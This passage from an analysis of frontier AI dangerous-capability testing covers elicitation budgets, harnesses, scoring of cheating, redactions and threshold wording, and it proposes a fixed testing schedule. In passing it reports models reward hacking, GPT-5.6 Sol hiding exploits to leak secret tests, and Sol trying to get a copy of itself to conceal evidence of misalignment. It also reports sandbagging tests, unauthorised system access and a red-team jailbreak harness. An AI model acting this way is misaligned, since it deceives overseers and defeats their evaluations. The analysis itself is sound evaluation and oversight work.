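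Suppose a model scores 30% with 10 million tokens, and its score rises by the full 59%, to about 48%, with 100 million. Another tenfold increase, to a billion tokens, would bring the score to about 65% if it adds the same 18 points, or 76% if it multiplies the score by 1.59 again. Either score would pass a 60% threshold that the model missed at 100 million tokens. The gains might also shrink and leave the model below the threshold, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which will happen. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $10,000, which a serious attacker could afford.

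METR has tested budgets of about that size on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project in which people try to train a small language model faster. Humans have achieved speedups of roughly 1% for an estimated $2,500 each. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that, of six AI models that worked on the task with up to $10,000 of computing power, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of 1 to 1.5%.

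More money made little difference to the older models because they lacked the ability to use it. A newer model may gain much more from a larger budget, so a developer can't safely reuse the budget at which an earlier model stopped improving.

The time budget can also change which of two models looks more dangerous. On two hacking benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Claude Opus 5 did well with a two-hour budget but fell behind Mythos 5 at six hours, as thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic says Opus 5 is a general-purpose model that it did not train specifically for hacking. Testers who stopped after two hours could have concluded that the lack of specific training made little difference.

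Models given the same time or token budget may still do different amounts of work. In simulations of office-style computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so Astra, the newer model, gets more done in an hour of testing. On CoBench, an internal test in which models diagnose faults that Anthropic's engineers once solved, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations within the same token budget, but doubts that this affected the score much. It says a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85% on the test.

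OpenAI expects extra computing power to help most where success is easy to check, as in many hacking tasks. A hacking agent can see whether it has got into a system, so it can try one approach after another. A model giving advice on growing a virus gets no such signal until someone does the laboratory work, so applying the 59% figure to biology tests would be a mistake.

### What a better harness adds

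A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attempt to break into a network may exceed that limit. Some harnesses therefore use compaction, which preserves the information the model still needs as the record grows. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges with compaction than without. Testers who didn't use it would have underestimated the model no matter how many tokens they allowed. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure".

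Better tools may also make elicitation faster. UK AISI's red team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness inserted the team's jailbreak into conversations and kept it in place when the safeguards blocked a request. If AI agents can write much of a harness, testers may get more elicitation done in ten days now than they did in 2024. But models can now do longer and more complicated work, which takes more effort to test.

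METR uses the same few harnesses across models, rather than the best one for each, so that differences in time horizon reflect the models and not the setup. OpenAI endorses this for comparisons. However, the resulting scores may fall well short of a model's limit. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for the Sol evaluation, and now asks outside testers of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex. It acknowledges that tuning a harness for each task and system is "currently impractical".

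Small weaknesses in a setup can add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance. If the losses are independent, 63% of the performance remains, or 39% if each setting preserves only 90%. Real settings interact, and a good choice for one can make up for a poor choice for another. The paper also gives an example based on published scores, in which a weaker harness preserves only 53% of performance. Some of that loss comes from the model, because the example compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one harness with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another.

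Gringras and Salahshoor mainly study academic research, where readers often can't tell how hard researchers tried to get a good score from a model. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models that they checked disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. System cards usually give more detail, but the finding matters for anyone who cites academic papers as evidence that AI can't do something.

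Some developers ask their staff what a model could do with a better harness instead of building one and testing it. None of the 16 people in Anthropic's internal survey on Opus 4.6 thought it could fully automate an entry-level remote research job, even with the elicitation and harnesses they expected in the near future. None of the 18 people surveyed on Opus 4.5 had thought that model could either. But Anthropic added that models with highly effective harnesses might plausibly not be "very far away" from the threshold. A survey can cover possibilities that nobody has time to test, but the answers are guesses by the developer's own employees about software that doesn't exist.

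### Why METR could not set a limit for Mythos 5

METR could set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities by testing alone only with tasks that were too hard for the model, but Mythos 5 solved some of the 38 hard tasks METR chose. Solving a task shows only that the model's limit is above that task's difficulty. More days with the same tasks could have raised the score further but could not have shown where it would stop rising.

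Even if a model failed all 38 tasks, it might still solve some of them on further attempts. A model with a 7.6% chance of solving each task would fail all 38 one time in 20, and it could be dangerous if used by someone willing to make many attempts.

Writing harder tasks is slow because someone has to check that each task has a solution and that the solution is graded as correct. OpenAI's playbook lists missing files, unreliable tools and unfair grading among the faults that can make a capable model fail. If testers rush to write new tasks in a ten-day window, they may mistake such faults for the model's limit.

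METR observed that Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and that in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Overall, METR thought the model was roughly in line with the trend across earlier models.

When METR assessed Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on past trends, and its own tests had become a supplement. In its findings, printed in Anthropic's system card, METR also mentions a source it can't disclose that made it more confident about the model's upper limit. In METR's tests, Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The model remained below expert level at writing an open-ended research report and at judging conceptual arguments.

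In the evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR similarly saw a substantial improvement on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It based this mainly on the speedrun, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but it was uncertain about this.

METR has since added harder tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these leave room for higher scores again, but people have to judge many of the answers, so repeating a test with several harnesses and budgets is expensive.

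Deeper access gave METR more evidence but didn't remove the uncertainty about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't interpret it themselves.

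A failed task is evidence of a limit only if the model was trying, and more time or better tools would not correct a score that a model had kept low on purpose. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, by suggesting that high scores might lead its developer to erase some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control runs. The result is therefore less reassuring about GPT-5.5's other scores than it would be if the model had not suspected a test.

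### Choosing how to score the finished runs

After the runs end, testers can still get very different results from the same transcripts. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which differ only in how they treat cheating, also have very different margins of error:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
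| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for measuring a strong model. Time horizons are uncertain even without this problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

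GPT-5.4 had a similar but smaller problem. Its horizon first appeared to be about 13 hours, but METR's reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, where the model exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, that correction equals almost five months of progress. For Sol, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours would equal more than 11 months, although the higher figure is well outside the range where METR trusts its tasks.

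No single way of scoring cheating is right. Suppose a model honestly solves three of ten tasks, honestly fails two and cheats on five. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those tasks are left out and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 30% is too low if the model could have solved some of the five tasks honestly. The 60% is misleading if the model cheated mainly on the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks are then easier.

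METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. Setting such a rule before the test prevents anyone from picking the most convenient figure afterwards, and METR published all three. But the rule produces the lowest figure, so it is the least cautious choice for claiming that a model is safe. METR also relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

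Cheating can also be evidence of a dangerous skill. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. An evaluator interested in hacking would not want to record that as a simple failure, even though it does not show that Sol can write the software the task asked for.

With more time, testers could fix the flaw and rerun those tasks, replacing a disputed result with a better one. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so testers could try clearer instructions too.

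When a request set off Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others included refusals and substitute answers in the score. Including them fairly reflects what customers receive. A score for Fable 5 alone is more useful for judging what someone who stole the weights could do, because the safeguards and the substitute model wouldn't affect them.

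### When it is reasonable to stop

OpenAI recommends that testers report a result as a lower bound if performance is still improving after they have pushed elicitation as far as is feasible. This is honest, but a lower bound can't show that a model is below a threshold. In the earlier token example, the model scored 48%, and the last tenfold increase in budget had added 18 points. The threshold was only 12 points higher, so another gain of that size would have put the model above it. If the last increase had added only two points, the testers would have had a much better reason to stop.

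Testers can also stop once they have spent more than any plausible attacker would. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of one success, where testers can measure it. If each attempt costs $500 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs $25,000 on average. That might deter a hobbyist, but a criminal group could pay it. This reasoning works less well for stolen or openly published weights. An attacker with cheap computing power could make many more attempts for the same money, and attempts usually get cheaper over the life of a model.

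A score at the top of the scale is another good reason to stop. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards and tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one. Even if the interrupted test counts as a failure, the institute could not have learned much more about either model on this network through more elicitation. It would need a harder network to find their limits.

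GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12 tests. If the tests were independent, a model with a 22% chance of success on each would fail all 12 one time in 20. The failures are strong evidence that Sol is much weaker than its successors on this network, but they don't rule out that it could sometimes get in, or that a better harness would help it.

Recent models have passed the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so Anthropic did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1, where another high score would have added little. The decision now depends more on how staff experience the model in their daily work, and nobody can plot that against days spent on elicitation.

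Evidence that a low score has stopped rising is much rarer. The NanoGPT results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 come closest, because up to $10,000 of computing power produced no real progress. In UK AISI's token experiment, by contrast, performance was still climbing when the budget ran out. In its summaries of the ten-day evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, METR calls the evidence preliminary and does not claim to have found the models' limits.

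If a score stops rising with more effort, the result would also need checking with a second harness. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at its maximum reasoning effort, where evaluators might reasonably have stopped, but it solved nearly everything with a different harness.

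## Do timing and reporting choices favour the developer?

Older checkpoints, short testing windows and weak harnesses tend to lower a score. On a dangerous-capability test, a score that is too low suits the developer, whether or not anyone intended it. It is harder to show that developers choose their timing and wording because the result is convenient. Some developers have made omissions that suited them, and Anthropic has used at least one convenient phrase, but developers have also volunteered damaging findings that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

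### Late and missing reports

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first model card 22 days later, on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released its flagship, Grok 4, on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August, after customers had been using the model for six weeks.

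Delaying safety results helps the developer because most press coverage and many customers' decisions come before the results are published, but a delay doesn't show that the results were bad. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card but published one for o3, a stronger reasoning model released two days later, so GPT-4.1 probably wasn't the company's most dangerous model. Google's "experimental" label is a weaker excuse, because it doesn't limit what the public can do with the model, and the Grok 4 delay is the hardest to defend.

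In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety results at launch for major models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Another six-week delay could also violate California's SB 53. Although some developers may still publish late, the more interesting omissions now concern models that a company uses but doesn't sell.

### A model for staff only

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, which it calls Model 2 and has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them.

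The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Model 2, the strongest model Anthropic had disclosed, had therefore faced fewer tests than weaker models on sale. This need not have been deliberate, since a company that builds its test suite around launches will test an unreleased model less.

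The size of Model 2's advance over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates that with roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a broad range of skills. Anthropic published both comparisons, though it could have played the model down by publishing only the first. It also admitted to being less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

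Leaving internal models out of the public record also makes progress look slower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with one jump, at Mythos. Adding the internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimated speed-up since October 2025 from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

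### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's July policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than, say, more computing power.

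In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

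The public sentence was true on Anthropic's central estimate, but it suggested a clear gap where the private text showed almost none. Readers could not have guessed that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be above the threshold. This is the closest thing outsiders have found to a documented case of wording that favours the developer.

In its November review, METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, but it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. So if Anthropic was wrong about the threshold, the consequences were modest.

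By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already met it. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

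That comparison depends on another choice of dates. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. Under the policy, however, the comparison should be with the company's fastest sustained rate. Suppose that rate was 20% above the average for METR's baseline period. A pace of twice the average would then be only 2/1.2, or 1.67, times the fastest rate, and the model would still be below the threshold. Anthropic and Cotra could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data without either misreporting anything.

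### Moving the line

A developer can also change the result by rewording the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give the relevant people significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold, a position that would have been hard to defend under the old wording.

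Mowshowitz considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger, but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help. He no longer takes thresholds literally. If a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to treat it as having crossed. He would make thresholds much harder to change, especially when a model is about to reach one, and thinks companies should make some real sacrifices to honour them.

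Anthropic benefited from rewording this capability level. It made the change when it already had models close to the level, and under the new wording it avoids a finding that would have required stronger safeguards. The change may still have been honest, since Anthropic did find its old capability levels ambiguous.

Karnofsky, a member of Anthropic's staff, remarked that risk assessment at the company had come under distorting pressure. When crossing a threshold could in principle oblige Anthropic to pause, everyone involved had a reason to hope that a model had not crossed it. The pressure should be weaker under the current policy, though a finding that a model has crossed a threshold can still lead to expensive safeguards.

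### Selection on a public leaderboard

Outsiders have measured selection most clearly on a commercial benchmark, where it pushed scores up. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena ahead of its Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would average two standard errors above their true level through luck alone. On the invented 100-task test used earlier, that would turn a true score of 50% into a reported 60%. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real, but readers of the leaderboard could not tell how much.

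This shows that developers will select among versions when the rules allow it and the result matters to them. It doesn't show that anyone picks the lowest score on a dangerous-capability test, though a low score is the convenient result there. The researchers could catch the practice because visitors to a public website voted on the private variants. When a company tests five checkpoints for bioweapons knowledge on its own computers, outsiders see only what the company or its evaluators publish.

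### What METR may publish

METR has described the terms of several recent assessments, and they differ a good deal:

| METR's work | The developer's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Four companies could redact information | METR marked every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR changed no conclusions |
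| Review of the August report's misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR evaluated Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It could still freely publish anything that relied only on public information. METR supported the arrangement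 as a way to try out third-party testing without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an even broader veto, which Anthropic didn't use. Two weeks later, Anthropic had narrower rights over another METR report but removed most of the key evidence from it. The amount redacted probably reflects how much METR had seen more than how much Anthropic wanted to hide. The METR staff read only the internal risk report for the October review, whereas for the November assessment METR had spent eleven weeks with training metrics, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers.

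Anthropic said the November redactions removed confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for withholding information in general, and adds that some of it could help malicious people. The explanation is credible, since a rival would want to know what has doubled Anthropic's pace. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

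The redacted evidence mostly supported the more alarming conclusion. Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted much of the other support for a speed-up, along with METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of it. The remaining public evidence is mainly the benchmark index, which puts the speed-up since October 2025 at about 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about as well. Someone who reads only the public text can therefore reasonably doubt a conclusion that METR based on stronger evidence. Anthropic did let METR publish that conclusion, which a company intent on hiding the result would have tried to prevent.

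METR could at least say where a redaction mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the earlier Frontier Risk Report, readers could take the absence of such a notice as assurance that nothing important was missing. Cotra argues that evaluators should go further and publish as much of the evidence as possible. If they give only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated thoroughly or favoured the company, and companies can hire friendly evaluators without being found out.

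Company staff may also have to be careful about what they tell evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, and Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press.

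### Bad news that developers volunteered

Anthropic's August report contains the best evidence that developers do not simply conceal unfavourable facts. It discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding a dangerous conversation would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

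Anthropic had a model search them, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company then wrote that, given the discovery, other similar failures were more likely, and it corrected its February report, raising the published risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that contractors had obtained a key giving them unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

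No outsider was about to discover the missing filters. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of periodic risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That presumption is hard to test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it check the draft for omissions. Anthropic published the output, which described the draft as largely faithful. The output also listed one fully redacted incident as among the most informative about the model's alignment, and included an argument that the report could have described it in abstract terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

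Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Anthropic cited recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The disclosures appear to have come after the report's coverage date of 15 July, so Anthropic could have used that date as an excuse to leave the rating unchanged.

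Anthropic's record on those incidents is mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. Members of Congress note in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that the first happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic reported the three cases on 30 July, only a week after it began searching its transcripts. But it began searching only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure on 21 July, and the lawmakers complain that Anthropic has refused to give them information they requested.

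OpenAI told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour. Both companies have also applied safeguards before anyone showed they were necessary, Anthropic for known biological and chemical weapons and OpenAI for Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's precautions slowed its own work, which makes them better evidence of good faith than cautious wording in a system card.

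### Which way the known errors point

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found another error in Anthropic's first risk report. The company had counted a missing answer in its survey of 16 staff as a "no", which made the model look slightly less capable. This miscount hardly mattered compared with the small size of the sample. Even if all 16 had said no, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar staff who would say yes would be 17%. With 15 answers, all no, it would be 18%.

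METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk if it had relied on the evidence in that report alone. It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

The survey miscount, the February biology rating and "not yet by a factor of 2" all made the danger look smaller. If such errors were equally likely in either direction, all three would understate the danger one time in eight, so the pattern is only weak evidence of a tendency to understate it. Critics also look harder for understated risks than for overstated ones, which weakens the evidence further. All three cases come from Anthropic, which has let outsiders check more of its internal evidence than most companies have. Critics will find fewer errors at a developer that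 publishes less, even if it makes just as many.

None of the three shows that anybody wanted a misleading result. A survey clerk can misread a blank, and nobody at Anthropic knew in February that the filters were off. There is a fairly good case that timing and reporting choices favour the developer in practice, because the omissions and the technical limits of testing mostly push in the same direction. The case that developers intend this relies on incentives, Karnofsky's remark and a few convenient word choices.

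### The records that would settle it

The most useful record would be a log of every dangerous-capability test on every checkpoint, with dates, scores and abandoned runs. Suppose a developer tests five equally capable checkpoints before each release and reports one. If the choice had nothing to do with the scores, the developer would report the lowest score in about two of every ten releases. The chance of reporting the lowest score in six or more of the ten would be below 1%.

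A company that always reported an early checkpoint would show the same pattern for an innocent reason, because early versions are usually weaker. Distinguishing this from deliberate selection requires knowing whether staff chose the checkpoint before or after they saw its score, so the log would have to record when they chose it as well as when they tested it. Developers' ordinary records of training runs, messages and software changes probably contain much of this information already, but only the developers hold them.

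Software records could also show when staff looked for faults in a test. If staff investigate most results above a threshold and few below it, the final scores will be too low even if every repair is correct. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic might be able to spot this pattern if they can see the logs of the company's own tests.

Anthropic has already told METR when certain models, including unreleased ones, became available to most employees. Comparing those dates with the dates of the first full set of tests for dangerous capabilities would show how long staff used each model before it was properly tested. METR also has its own drafts and knows what Anthropic removed from them, but the contract prevents it from showing readers the difference.

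Public bodies could see more than METR can publish. The EU's AI Office receives full reports from companies that follow the Code of Practice, and could compare how they justify their choice of model version. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He wants lawmakers to see the unredacted METR report and everything else the company and its chief executive know about the speed-up. A subpoena could also cover the testing logs, which no company has offered to publish.

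## What a fixed testing schedule would require, and whether it would hold

A developer could promise, before testing starts, to keep a testing log and follow set rules for the choices it records, rather than wait for a subpoena. The schedule below does this for Larch, an invented model whose developer wants to show that the model scores below 60% on an invented test of 100 hacking tasks. All the numbers are illustrative.

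### A schedule for an invented model

1. Before the first test, the developer lodges a dated plan with an outside body. The plan fixes the tasks, the scoring, the treatment of refusals and cheating, and what the developer will do if Larch reaches 60%.
2. Staff test Larch every eight weeks, or whenever the computing power spent on its training has grown by half since the last test, whichever comes first.
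3. The final report lists every checkpoint tested, with dates and scores. The highest score decides whether Larch has crossed the threshold.
4. If training continues for more than ten working days after the last test, staff test the new version before release.
5. Testers spend at least ten working days on elicitation with a nearly finished checkpoint. They score it every five days, with ten attempts at each task, and stop when five more days have added less than 3 points.
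6. A flow chart accounts for every run that testers started, dropped and reported.
7. A log records each departure from the plan, with the date, the reason, and whether staff had already seen the scores.

Tests earlier in training can use whatever harness exists at the time. A late retest reuses the finished harness, so it should take days instead of weeks.

If staff tested five equally capable checkpoints with one attempt at each task and chose the one with the highest score, that score would overstate Larch's ability by almost 5 points on average. Ten attempts at each task would cut the error to about 1.5 points, and a developer could pay for more attempts to reduce it further.

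The flow chart matters because dropping runs can change the result. Suppose Larch succeeds in 670 of the 1,000 runs in its final test, and staff then find that it cheated in 100 of those. Counting the 100 as failures gives 57%, below the threshold, while leaving them out gives 63%, above it. The plan has to specify beforehand how to count such runs, and the chart lets readers check that staff followed it. Medical researchers who follow CONSORT account for their patients in much the same way.

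Testing every eight weeks could miss the whole period when a model is used inside the company before it is announced. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The trigger based on training compute would not help if training had already ended. A better schedule would also require a test before most employees can use the model.

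### How much of this existing standards already cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly run test can meet every criterion if it describes the test properly.

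STREAM deals with model versions fairly well. It requires a report to state whether any version tested was identical to the one released. If none was, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in capability, though a brief description in words is enough. OpenAI's remark about "incremental post-training improvements" in o1 might therefore have qualified.

STREAM calls for reports to state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, but not when the tests took place relative to training. For full credit on elicitation, a report must give the limits on tokens or time, and another criterion covers the number of runs. None of the 28 criteria covers why testers stopped or how many runs they dropped.

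STREAM comes closest to requiring a fixed plan when it asks what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered those conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, this requirement would be met even by a report that truthfully said the developer had not registered them. STREAM's sample answer is more demanding, with a developer giving the British and American government institutes five conditions before testing, any three of which would raise the model's risk rating if met.

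*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the more detailed of their time. None fully described its elicitation or included concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

They also found a case that shows why a plan should fix the answer format. On a virology test where the model picks one answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio asked the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI published its result before SecureBio had published its recommended format, so it did not choose between the formats after seeing both sets of scores. But a developer that had both sets could have reported either a nine-point gain or no gain.

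OpenAI's recommendations of May 2026 cover effort more fully than STREAM does. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report the harness, tools and reasoning setting, the number of turns, tokens and retries, the time taken and the cost. Evaluators should also explain how they looked for cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. OpenAI asks them to name the model they tested, but not the checkpoint or the test date. The recommendations include no testing schedule or stopping rule.

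OpenAI wants evaluators to use harnesses "chosen up front" when comparing models. It does not ask for this when the aim is to find a model's limit, which makes sense because testers can't name the best harness before they have looked for it. They can still decide in advance how long to look and what would make them stop.

Two other documents cover smaller parts of the schedule. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether a public, timestamped plan existed before anyone built the test. Such a plan guards against designing a test around a desired result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance involving several governments' AI institutes, asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested and report the uncertainty.

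The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains some version of most of the rules, usually without a number:

| Rule for Larch | Closest existing text | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Dated plan | European Commission: company framework sent to the AI Office within five business days of approval | A plan for one model's tests, lodged before the first score |
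| Test dates | European Commission: lighter tests at trigger points such as time, computing power or user access | Fixed numbers, with the earlier trigger deciding |
| All checkpoints, highest score | European Commission: all relevant results, compared across versions | The highest score decides |
| Retest after more training | European Commission: new assessment before selling a changed model, if the change seriously undermines the safety case | A limit in working days |
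| Minimum effort and stopping | OpenAI: report tokens, retries, time and cost. European Commission: 20 business days as an example | A rule for when to stop |
| Flow chart of runs | McCaslin and colleagues: number of runs | Runs started and dropped |
| Log of departures | European Commission: review at least yearly of departures from the framework, with reasons | Departures from a test plan, dated against the scores |

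Keeping a log of deviations from the plan takes little work. Gringras and Salahshoor registered the protocol for their study of academic AI research and listed their departures from it in a section of the paper. However, their timestamp shows only that the plan existed before they posted the manuscript, not that it existed before they had results. Larch's developer would have to file its plan before the first run.

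### When the testers would stop

If Larch follows the elicitation curve used throughout, 70(1 − e^(−t/8)), the five-day checks give these results:

| Working day | Score | Points added in the last five days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
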